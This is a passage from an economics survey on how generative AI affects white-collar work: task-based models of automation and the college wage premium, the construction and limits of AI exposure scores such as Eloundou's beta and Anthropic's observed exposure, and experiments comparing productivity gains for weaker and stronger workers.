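The result contains σ instead of λ because displaced workers can take over other tasks. Suppose the firm's analysts check 15 client details an hour and clerks could check 10. At the old wages, each check costs $2.17 when an analyst does it and $2.25 when a clerk does. If losing the invoices lowers clerks' pay by 5 percent, a clerk's check costs $2.14 and the firm gives the work to the clerks. Such reassignments limit the fall in clerks' pay. Acemoglu and colleagues set λ at 0.5, using an estimate from Danish manufacturing. At that value, if no task could move between the two groups, a 5 percent loss of tasks would change relative pay by 10 percent.

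Acemoglu and Restrepo say that σ does not mediate the effect of automation. It still affects the size of the change in the premium, since at σ = 6 the same 5 percent loss would move the premium by only 0.8 percent. But σ cannot change the direction, although it can in the two-skill model. If AI takes over graduates' tasks, the premium falls at any σ. The high recent estimates of σ make that fall smaller, but they make the fall larger when the two-skill model is applied to a tool that mainly helps less skilled workers.

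### When real wages fall

The equation describes relative pay. Whether the displaced group also ends up poorer depends on two opposing effects.

The displacement effect is the fall in demand for a group of workers when machines take over tasks they performed. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when automation makes output cheaper and firms sell more of it. If an accounting firm can charge less for bookkeeping, it wins more clients and needs people to do the remaining tasks for them. The productivity effect helps every group of workers, while the displacement effect mainly hurts the group that lost tasks.

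The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If a clerk posts an invoice for 75 cents and software does it for 70, the firm saves 7 percent. The clerk loses the whole task, but the firm is hardly any more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. If the software cost 10 cents an invoice, the clerk would lose the same task, but the firm could cut its prices a good deal.

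Suppose graduates and non-graduates each receive half of total pay, σ is 1.4, and machines take over 5 percent of graduates' tasks. If the machines do those tasks 5 percent more cheaply, graduates' real pay falls by about 1.7 percent in the model and non-graduates' rises by about 1.9 percent. If the saving is 30 percent, roughly what studies of industrial robots have found, graduates still lose about 1.0 percent and non-graduates gain about 2.5 percent. The saving would have to be around 70 percent for graduates to gain. These figures are approximations for small changes, but they show that automation can cut costs substantially and still lower the pay of the people it displaces.

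Average pay rises in all these cases. This assumes that firms can buy as much capital as they want at a constant price, that markets are competitive, and that doubling all inputs doubles output. In the basic model everyone finds work at some wage, so a group that loses tasks takes a pay cut but nobody becomes unemployed. In a real labour market wages adjust slowly, so some of the harm could come as job losses instead.

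Acemoglu and colleagues list three conditions for automation to lower a group's real wage: the displacement must be concentrated on that group, the group must be a poor substitute for workers who were not displaced, and the cost saving must be small. Displaced workers who can easily do other people's jobs compete for them, which spreads the loss to other groups. Acemoglu and colleagues call these spillovers ripple effects and estimate that an American group bears about 45 percent of a direct shock to demand for its work, while other groups bear the rest. The spillovers are strongest between workers of similar education and age. A group can therefore lose pay even if none of its own tasks are automated, as when displaced clerks apply for jobs in shops.

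### New tasks and better tools

Automation alone would steadily shrink the share of work that people do, but new tasks add to it. Radiology became an occupation because of advances in X-ray equipment, and nobody worked as a programmer before there were computers. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that new tasks affect the college premium by the same rule as automation, with the sign reversed. If graduates are best at the new tasks, and these equal 5 percent of the tasks graduates already had, graduates' relative pay rises by 3.6 percent at σ = 1.4, which would cancel the effect of losing 5 percent of their tasks to machines. New tasks that suit non-graduates narrow the premium.

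Technology can also move a task from one group of workers to another. Acemoglu and Restrepo call it standardisation when a complex task becomes simple enough for less skilled workers to do cheaply. Factories did this to artisans' work. The opposite change, skill upgrading, reorganises a simple task so that skilled workers do it better.

People often call a technology "augmenting" if it works alongside workers, but in the task model its effect on their pay depends on which tasks it improves. Suppose a tool makes graduates 10 percent more productive in everything, including tasks that other people now do. With σ = 1.4, graduates' relative pay rises by about 2.9 percent because they take over some of those tasks. If the tool instead makes them 10 percent faster only at tasks they already perform, they take over no new tasks, and the price of their output falls because firms don't want many more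 drafts or reports when these become cheaper. With λ = 0.5 and the same σ, the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues imply that graduates' relative pay falls by about 3.6 percent. If the two groups start with equal shares of total pay, graduates' real pay would still rise by about 3 percent, but non-graduates' would rise by about 7 percent.

### Evidence from industries

Testing the model requires a measure of how many tasks machines took over, and no statistical agency collects one. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the labour share, the part of an industry's income that goes to its workers, which falls when machines replace people. For 44 American industries, they measured changes in the labour share over five-year periods and subtracted the part that changes in wages and capital costs could explain. They counted the remaining declines as displacement and the remaining increases as new tasks. They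 then tested whether the total pay of college workers had grown relative to that of high-school workers in industries with more displacement or more new tasks.

Between 1987 and 2016, an extra 10 percent of displacement in an industry was associated with an 8 percent larger increase in relative demand for college workers. Displacement explains about 30 percent of the differences between industries in that increase. An extra 10 percent of new tasks was associated with a 7 percent increase, which suggests that most of the new tasks went to graduates. Between 1947 and 1987, by contrast, industries with more new tasks shifted towards workers without degrees.

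The contribution to the whole economy is smaller. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that displacement could account for at most 0.44 percentage points a year of growth in relative demand for graduates after 1987, less than a fifth of the total of about 2.4 points. Their measure is also indirect, and would count a fall in an industry's labour share as automation even if it happened because a few large firms gained the power to raise prices.

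### Evidence from groups of workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo improved the measure in a 2022 paper, and Acemoglu and colleagues extended it in the 2025 survey. They compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States, and followed each group's pay from 1980 to 2016.

They estimate each group's loss of tasks in three steps:

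1. They predict how much of the fall in each industry's labour share came from automation, using its spending on specialised software and machinery and its adoption of robots.
2. They assume that this automation displaced only people in routine occupations, and divide the loss between groups according to how much of the industry's routine work each group did in 1980.
3. They add up each group's losses across all the industries that employed it.

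The measure of new tasks is the number of job titles that first appeared in the government's occupation lists of 1977, 1991 and 2000, credited to the groups of workers in those occupations.

Over the period, American workers lost an average of 19 percent of their tasks to automation and gained 22 percent from new ones. Workers without a degree lost between 20 and 30 percent, graduates lost far less, and the new tasks went disproportionately to the educated. When a group lost an extra 10 percent of its tasks, its pay fell by about 12 percent relative to other groups and its hours of work per person fell by 8 percent. An extra 10 percent of new tasks was associated with 8.5 percent higher relative pay and 26 percent more hours.

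Automation and new tasks together account for 67 percent of the differences in pay growth between the groups. Automation accounts for 46 percent and new tasks for about 20, but this split is uncertain because the groups that lost the most tasks also gained the fewest new ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues test this explanation against skill-biased technological change, under which pay should move together for everyone with the same schooling. They control for education, sex and the growth of different industries. The task measures still account for about 80 percent of the differences in pay growth, while all the controls together explain only 4 to 6 percent. This is strong evidence against the older theory, though the controls are a crude stand-in for it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) find that the link with automation also holds after accounting for Chinese imports, offshoring, minimum wages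 and union coverage.

Comparisons between groups cannot show whether automation made anyone poorer in absolute terms, because the productivity effect raises everyone's pay. Using the full model, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that automation raised output by 20 percent between 1980 and 2016 but lowered the average real wage of high-school graduates by 4.3 percent. The calculation assumes that automation cut the cost of every automated task by 30 percent, a figure that comes from factory robots. If office software saved less, the loss to high-school graduates was larger.

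The assumption that automation displaces only people in routine occupations matters most for AI, because a language model can draft a report without anyone having written down the rules. The assumption suits the period before 2016, when software mostly did work that someone had reduced to rules. It implies that an analyst who drafts reports is almost safe from automation, while a bookkeeper is not. The premium equation still applies, but the list of routine occupations no longer shows whose share of tasks is shrinking.

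## Which white-collar tasks AI can do, and how exposure is measured

A language model learns from examples, so it can do work that nobody has reduced to rules. After training on an enormous body of text and code, it can draft an audit report in the usual form. To find out whose work AI could affect, economists rate whether AI could speed up each task in an occupation and combine the ratings into an exposure score.

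### Old tasks and new ones

Routine cognitive tasks are still among the easiest to automate. *Labor market impacts*, a 2026 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude covers 67 percent of data entry keyers' work. Language models can also do routine work that older software handled badly. A bookkeeping program needs the supplier's name and the amount entered in the right fields, but a language model can find them in a rambling email.

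Many non-routine tasks have become as easy to hand over to AI as routine ones. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) lists work that a chatbot could speed up without extra software, including writing and editing text, programming, translating, summarising documents and answering questions about them. Human raters judged translators, public relations specialists and poets to be among the most exposed. Exposure was higher in jobs that rely on writing or programming and lower in jobs that rely on science or critical thinking. Dishwashers and stonemasons were among the 34 occupations with no exposed tasks.

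### From a task description to a score

The scores that Eloundou and colleagues produced are the ones that later studies use most. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that succeeded the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether an average worker with access to a language model could finish in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. The raters gave one of three labels:

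- E0, no exposure: the model would not halve the time. Repairing factory equipment is an example.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone would halve the time.
- E2, exposure through software: a chatbot alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could. Prescribing allergy medicine is an example, because the model can suggest a diagnosis and write up the notes while a doctor makes the decision.

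The raters labelled tasks that depend on handling images separately, as E3, and Eloundou and colleagues then merged these into E2. They calculated three scores for each occupation. The lowest, α, is the share of tasks with the label E1. The highest, ζ, is the share with either E1 or E2. Their preferred score lies halfway between:

β = share of E1 tasks + 0.5 × share of E2 tasks

GPT-4 rated every task alongside the human raters. For example, its ratings give court reporters, who make the written record of a trial, an α of 92.9 percent and a β of 96.4 percent. Those figures fit 14 tasks, of which 13 are E1 and one is E2. Thirteen out of 14 is 92.9 percent, and counting the E2 task as half gives 13.5 out of 14, or 96.4 percent. This version weights all tasks equally. In others, Eloundou and colleagues give the tasks that O\*NET lists as core twice the weight of supplementary ones.

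The weight of 0.5, which stands for the extra investment that new software would need, is a judgement that matters a great deal in office work. GPT-4 rated every task of accountants and auditors as E1 or E2, so their ζ is 100 percent, while their β could be as low as 50 percent. Eloundou and colleagues report that 19 percent of American workers are in occupations where at least half of the tasks are exposed. In the human ratings, the figure is 3 percent if E2 tasks are left out and 49 percent if they count in full.

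The ratings are also less certain than a score with a decimal place suggests. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 81 percent of the time, but each gave that label to only about 15 percent of tasks, so two raters assigning it at random at that rate would have agreed about 75 percent of the time. They agreed much better on β, with a correlation of 0.59. The human raters knew AI well but knew little about most occupations. They also labelled general activities more often than specific tasks, even though an activity such as "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers the work of both an online merchant and a casino cashier.

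### The Felten index

Felten, Raj and Seamans built an older index from abilities instead of tasks. They linked what AI systems can do to the human abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation, such as understanding written text, and gave high scores to occupations that depend on the abilities where AI is strong. Judges can score high on such an index because their work requires a lot of reading and reasoning, whether or not courts would let AI do any of it.

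The two scales also mean different things. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the Felten index covers 774 occupations and has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. A score of 1 therefore places an occupation one standard deviation above average but doesn't show what share of its tasks is exposed to AI. When Eloundou and colleagues held other exposure measures constant, the Felten index had almost no relationship with their own measure.

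### Automating and complementary use

Both measures estimate what AI could do. The Anthropic Economic Index records what people do with it, by matching samples of Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. It also sorts conversations by how people work with the model. In automating use, the model does the task with little or no input from the user. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts as automating both a single instruction, such as asking the model to translate a document, and a series of corrections, such as asking it to edit an email and then make it more casual. In complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, the user and the model work on the task together.

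In November 2025, Anthropic classed 52 percent of conversations with Claude on its website as complementary and 45 percent as automating. Anthropic had reported in September 2025 that 77 percent of use by businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software was automating. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that this business share had fallen sharply by February 2026.

The same task can fall into either category. In the June 2026 data, a typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. Claude Code is a version of Claude that works through longer jobs on its own, and a typical session there that produced a blog post contained a single instruction from a person. A rating of the task "write a blog post" could not have predicted whether a company would use chat or Claude Code.

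Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* combines data on how people use Claude with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as possible for AI and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Uses that automate a task get full weight, and uses that complement the worker get half. Each occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75 percent. Computing and mathematical occupations as a group score 33 percent, compared with 94 percent on the theoretical measure. Thirty percent of American workers are in occupations that score zero.

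Anthropic sells Claude, the model it is measuring, so it has a commercial interest in how useful Claude appears. Because it publishes only aggregated results, outsiders cannot check how it sorted the conversations. Its data also cover only its own customers, so they leave out a lawyer who uses a specialised legal product instead. A conversation about a legal contract may also come from someone who is not a lawyer. About 30 percent of the users who answered Anthropic's 2026 survey worked in computing or mathematics, which employ 4 percent of Americans.

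### Who is exposed

Computers mostly took over tasks from workers without degrees, whereas AI exposure is highest among graduates. The table gives the average β in the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues for occupations grouped by the education typically needed to enter them.

| Education typically needed | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No formal credential | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High-school diploma | 0.20 | 0.25 |
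| Associate's degree | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Master's degree | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Doctoral or professional degree | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Exposure levels off or falls slightly for workers with more than a bachelor's degree, so a junior analyst's job is at least as exposed as a surgeon's or a professor's.

Exposure also rises with pay. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, calculate an average β of 0.18 for the lowest-paid fifth of American workers and 0.50 for the highest-paid fifth.

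Women are more exposed than men. Anthropic compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent who had none, using survey data from just before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The exposed group was 16 percentage points more likely to be female and earned 47 percent more on average. About 17 percent of the exposed group had graduate degrees, compared with under 5 percent of the unexposed group. But among Claude users in the 2026 survey, the share of sessions used for automation was 7 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. Only 12 percent of the respondents were women, so this may not hold for women who rarely use AI.

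None of these scores separates junior from senior workers. O\*NET puts a 23-year-old who drafts accounts and a colleague who has reviewed them for twenty years in the same occupation, so both get the same score. But among the Claude users Anthropic surveyed, those with at least 15 years' experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their work than people in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points.

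### How well the measures agree

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how far AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning, which is training through trial and scored feedback. Across 894 occupations, its ratings have a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with β, but the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43 when physical tasks are removed from both measures.

Most of the agreement, then, is that desk work is more exposed than physical work. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) similarly concludes that the Felten index and the GPT-4 ratings largely capture how much mental work a job involves. The measures are much weaker at showing which desk jobs are more exposed than others, which is the more useful question for white-collar workers.

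*Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026) compares seven exposure measures with the use of Claude in 586 occupations. The measures rank the occupations roughly in order of actual use, but people in computing use Claude more than their scores imply, and office and administrative staff use it less. Mouchel and colleagues looked only at tasks that the 2023 ratings marked as possible for AI. When they paired a task that people do with Claude with one that people do not, the exposure score β ranked the first higher only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

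Exposure scores also depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication by Yin and others, who applied the 2023 instructions with three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. A sensible precaution is to repeat an analysis with several measures, as *AI and Jobs* (2025), a study by the American think tank EIG, does with five.

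### What a score leaves open

A high exposure score does not show whether pay or employment in an occupation will rise or fall. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately define exposure to include both AI helping workers and AI replacing them.

The E1 label also omits the task model's distinction between giving workers a better tool and taking a task away from them. It applies both to tasks that AI makes twice as fast and to tasks that AI does entirely. A task that AI shortens by 40 percent counts as not exposed.

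The method also assumes that a job is the sum of its listed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues concede that this may miss unlisted skills, and that most of their analysis would be invalid if jobs do not divide into tasks this way. A partner at an accounting firm, for example, may be most valuable for noticing when a client's explanation does not make sense, a skill not listed in any task description.

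Exposure scores are also a poor guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI. The 2023 ratings count authorising prescription refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can all hold a firm back. Firms that do adopt AI may not dismiss anyone. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often required the company to reorganise roles, which takes time. As Anthropic's customers, these companies are probably further along than most.

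Observed exposure may predict changes in employment slightly better than β does. For every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the US government's forecast of an occupation's employment growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower, while β has no such link to the forecasts. But the relationship is weak, and the forecasts may be wrong.

### Scores from 2023 and AI in 2026

The raters in 2023 worked from a description of a much weaker model than today's. It could take in about 2,000 words, had no information from the past year and could not handle images. They rated retrieving current facts from the internet and summarising longer documents as E2 because someone would first have to build the software, but ordinary chatbots now do both.

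The Remote Labor Index tests AI more directly by giving agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. This is a harder test than the one behind exposure scores, because the agent has to deliver the whole project, not just halve the time the work takes. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects.

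AI has improved a good deal since then, and a score fixed in 2023 cannot reflect those advances. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that the new Fable model had designed three working electronic devices from scratch and had helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The low ratings for scientific work are also dated. Anthropic reports that the same model solved two open problems in black hole physics, although scientists still spend much of their day on laboratory work.

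Mouchel and colleagues built an updated index by using seven openly available models to rate the exposure of 18,796 tasks to a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and use office software with the worker's permission. They gave the models news and research about AI and instructed them to base each rating on the most time-consuming part of the task. One version of the index uses these ratings unchanged, and another adjusts them to match the observed use of Claude.

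The average score fell from 0.35 under the 2023 ratings to 0.30, or 0.25 after the adjustment. Six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had, but the newer models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the category that depends on software that does not yet exist, compared with 41 percent for GPT-4. The table shows the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations with scores above 0.5, depending on how much weight tasks in this category receive.

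| Weight on tasks that need extra software | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

More workers count as exposed under the new ratings than under the old ones if the weight is zero, but far fewer do if it is one. Whether exposure has risen or fallen since 2023 therefore depends on the choice of weight, which no data can settle.

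The adjustment changed some occupations' exposure scores substantially. Scores fell for jobs that depend on physical presence or real-time events, such as court reporters (from 0.96 to 0.21). They rose for paralegals (from 0.53 to 0.86) and market research analysts (from 0.50 to 0.89). The adjusted scores are probably too low, because the seven models are small by current standards and the adjustment gives half the weight to the most cautious of them. The adjustment also rates as unexposed nearly a quarter of the tasks for which Anthropic records significant use of Claude at work.

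Researchers who study employment mostly use the scores to rank occupations, and the ranking has changed less than the scores themselves. The correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.91. The 2023 scores also have the advantage of predating most firms' adoption of AI, so later changes in jobs cannot have influenced them. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which rates the same tasks with a 2026 model, acknowledges that its own ratings lack this advantage. But a study that relies on the 2023 scores will treat court reporters as among the most exposed workers in the country and paralegals as only moderately exposed, which will make any effect on paralegals harder to find.

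## Who gains most from AI on the same task

Experiments can show whether AI helps novices or veterans more, which exposure scores can't. Researchers give an AI tool to some of the people doing a job and compare their output with that of the rest. In most early experiments, the weakest workers gained most, which seemed to reverse skill bias. Later results are more mixed, and even where AI narrows the gap in output, it may not narrow the gap in pay.

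### The early experiments

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents for a large American company that sells business software. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat. From late 2020, the company gave some of them an assistant that suggested replies. It was built on GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, and trained on past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents.

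Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents who had the assistant from the start performed as well after two months as others did after more than six. (The 2023 working paper gave 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices, so both sets of figures are in circulation.)

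The company randomised access only in a pilot with about 50 agents. In the main rollout, managers decided who got the assistant and when, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how output changed for agents with and without it. The pilot gave similar results.

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment run in early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals recruited online, including managers, marketers and grant writers. Each did two short writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email, and could earn a bonus for good work. A random half got access to ChatGPT before the second task.

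The ChatGPT group finished the second task about 40 percent faster than the control group, and graders scored its work 18 percent higher. People with low grades on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale. People with high grades kept them and saved about ten minutes. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the ChatGPT group.

Later in 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. About half the consultants worked on 18 product-development tasks chosen to suit the model. Those with AI completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced better answers. Consultants who had scored below average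 on a test task improved by 43 percent, and those above average by 17 percent.

The other consultants analysed a business problem the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Of those working without AI, 84 percent got the right answer, compared with 71 percent of those using GPT-4 and 60 percent of those using GPT-4 with the guide. Graders still found the AI users' write-ups more coherent. The larger gains for weaker consultants therefore apply only to tasks that GPT-4 could do well.

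Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined randomised trials of GitHub Copilot with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. At the time, Copilot suggested code as the developer typed. Developers who used it completed 26 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent. Recent hires and junior developers used Copilot more and gained more from it, but only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels, and Cui and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

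| Study | Workers | Tool | Average gain | Weaker or newer workers | Stronger or more experienced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | GPT-3 assistant, 2020–21 | 15% more problems solved an hour | 36% | No significant change |
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | ChatGPT, 2023 | 40% less time, 18% higher grades | Higher grades, less time | Same grades, less time |
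| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | GPT-4, 2023 | 12% more tasks, 25% faster | 43% better scores | 17% better scores |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more pull requests | Larger gain | Smaller gain |

### Newer trials

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 first-year customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in early 2024. About half, chosen at random, got an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Those agents identified problems 7.9 percent faster and their ratings rose by 1.2 percent, but just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem.

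Agents with poor ratings before the trial gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers had to get back in touch. These agents handled several chats at once, and they spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found a similar but smaller decline in quality among the best agents. They suggest that the assistant may distract good agents or lead them to accept a passable reply instead of writing a better one.

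The early experiments compared people in the same occupation, who often had similar schooling, so they reveal little about the college premium. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, designed a trial to fill that gap. In late 2025 they gave 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 an email from their boss presenting a business problem. Participants had to study several sources, diagnose the problem and write a reply. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

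The researchers counted people as highly educated if they had completed more than half of a degree or other course after high school. This group outscored the rest by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. AI raised the scores of less-educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of the highly educated by 0.83. In the chat records, highly educated participants used the assistant somewhat better, for instance by writing more detailed prompts. The study is the most direct evidence that AI can narrow the difference in output between education groups, but its task required no specialist knowledge, unlike most jobs that require a degree.

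*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a trial in which o1-preview, a model that reasons step by step before answering, improved the quality of legal work on most of the tasks tested. It also cites a 2024 study of eleven Danish occupations in which chatbot users reported saving only about 2.8 percent of their working hours. A large gain on a task that suits AI can still save little time over a whole working week.

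### When stronger workers gain more

In several other studies, AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Otis and colleagues ran a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs in which GPT-4 gave business advice over WhatsApp. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the advice made no difference on average, but revenue rose by 15 percent among entrepreneurs who were already doing well and fell by 8 percent among those who were doing badly. Roldán-Monés found that AI helped stronger participants more in a university debating competition, and Kim and colleagues found the same in investment analysis.

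The evidence on software developers is mixed. Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniotti and others that used data on more than 160,000 developers and found gains mainly among experienced ones, with little sign of any among those early in their careers. This conflicts with the Copilot trials. The Daniotti study is much larger than the trials, but it did not randomise access to AI, so experienced developers may differ from beginners in when and why they adopt it.

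The type of task explains part of the difference. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, a short prompt described the whole assignment, and most people submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. An entrepreneur has to work out what to ask, judge whether the advice suits the business and carry it out. Bad advice can lose money, and a struggling entrepreneur may be less able to recognise it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats the ability to use AI well as a separate skill that determines who benefits. In its trial, some training and a more structured way of working made results more even without lowering the average.

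But the difficulty of the work can't be the whole explanation, because the consultants had demanding tasks and the weaker ones still gained most.

### How the effect can reverse

In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2025) list ten experiments, of which seven narrowed the gap between workers and three widened it. They offer a formal explanation, arguing that the result depends on how good the tool is compared with each worker and on whether people who are good at one part of the job also tend to be good at the rest.

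In the simplest version of their model, a job has two tasks and a worker's output is

Y = (L1 × L2)^(1/2)

where L1 and L2 are the worker's skill at each task. If a tool can do task 1 at level A, the worker uses it only when A is higher than L1, and A then replaces L1 in the formula.

Suppose an analyst at an accounting firm scores 4 at drafting reports and 9 at checking them, and a partner scores 16 and 36. In this invented example, output is the square root of the product of the two scores, so the analyst's output is 6 and the partner's is 24. The firm then buys a tool that drafts reports but can't check them.

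| Tool's drafting score | Analyst's output | Partner's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| 9 | 9 | 24 | 15 |
| 16 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 36 | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| 64 | 24 | 48 | 24 |

Until the tool drafts better than the partner, only the analyst uses it, and the gap between their output shrinks. After that, both use it and start from equally good drafts, but the partner checks them better, so each improvement in the tool adds more to the partner's output. An experiment with an early version of the tool would find that AI helps the analyst more, while the same experiment with a later version would find that it helps the partner more.

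The reversal depends partly on how one measures the gap. Benzell and Myers measure it as the difference in output. The ratio of the partner's output to the analyst's falls from 4 to 2 in this example and stays there. But if a good draft cannot make up for poor checking, the ratio also falls and then rises. In the extreme case where output depends only on the task done worse, it falls from 4 to 1.8 and then returns to 4.

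AI can also widen or narrow the gap between two workers from the start, depending on which skill it supplies. A consultant might score 36 at persuading clients and 4 at spreadsheets, while a less productive colleague scores 4 and 9. Their outputs are 12 and 6. A spreadsheet tool with a score of 9 raises the stronger consultant's output to 18 and does nothing for the colleague, which doubles the gap. A persuasion tool with the same score instead raises the colleague's output to 9 and leaves the stronger consultant's at 12, which halves the original gap.

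Benzell and Myers think the first pattern, in which the same people are better at everything, is more common in office work. Among 1,618 employed Americans who had taken the SAT, a college admission test, the correlation between mathematical and verbal scores was 0.61, and it was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. The early tools were also better than weak workers but not the best ones. Under those conditions, the model predicts that the gap between weak and strong workers narrows, as most experiments found. It predicts that the gap widens once the tools overtake the best workers at some tasks but not others. The pattern may differ within a single firm, because if the firm hires people of similar overall ability, those who are better at one task will tend to be worse at another.

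The model assumes that people know when the tool is better than they are. The consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answers did not know this, and the Kenyan entrepreneurs who lost revenue probably didn't either. The model also leaves out differences in skill at using AI, which Benzell and Myers acknowledge could change its predictions.

In the model, if tools become better than everyone at every task, workers no longer differ in output because none of them adds anything the tool could not do alone. That equality gives little reason to expect higher pay.

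### Why output gains do not forecast pay

These experiments hold constant who does which tasks, how many people work and what customers pay. A firm can change all three once it has the tool.

Suppose an insurer's novices each settle 10 claims a day and its experts each settle 20. With an AI assistant, a novice settles 14 and an expert 21. Novices' output rises by 40 percent and experts' by 5 percent, so an expert now settles 1.5 times as many claims as a novice instead of twice as many. Researchers who ran this as an experiment would report that AI had narrowed the productivity gap.

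The team can now settle 322 claims a day, but cheaper settlement doesn't cause more accidents. If the insurer still receives 280 claims a day, it can dismiss either three novices or two experts. Dismissing the experts saves more money if an expert earns more than 1.5 times a novice's wage, and dismissing the novices saves more if an expert earns less than that. The experiment didn't measure wages. It also left out other work, such as handling complaints or training new staff, which might be a reason to keep the experts.

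At other firms the productivity effect could save these jobs. If the wage bill stays the same, the labour cost of each case falls by 13 percent, and a firm that passed this saving on to customers and won 15 percent more work would need all eighteen people. Noy and Zhang think that demand for programming could grow in this way, but are less sure about advertising.

Pay also depends on how many people can do the job. Noy and Zhang point out that if programmers need expertise to correct the AI's code, experts stay scarce and their pay could rise. If basic knowledge is enough, many more people could do the work, and pay could fall even though each programmer produces more. The two-skill model can forecast relative pay from a gain for novices, but only with an estimate of how readily employers substitute novices for experts, which none of these experiments provides.

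Performance pay can give workers some of the gain for a while. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a support agent's pay, so agents who solved more problems may have earned more until the company raised its targets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on individual pay. They also could not see whether the company changed its hiring. They note that it could respond to better novices by hiring more of them or by looking for AI that could replace them.

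In Noy and Zhang's 2023 study, graders scored ChatGPT's unedited answers as highly as the answers participants submitted with its help. The weaker writers caught up because nearly everyone was handing in the same kind of text, which an employer could have got without either the weaker or the stronger writer.

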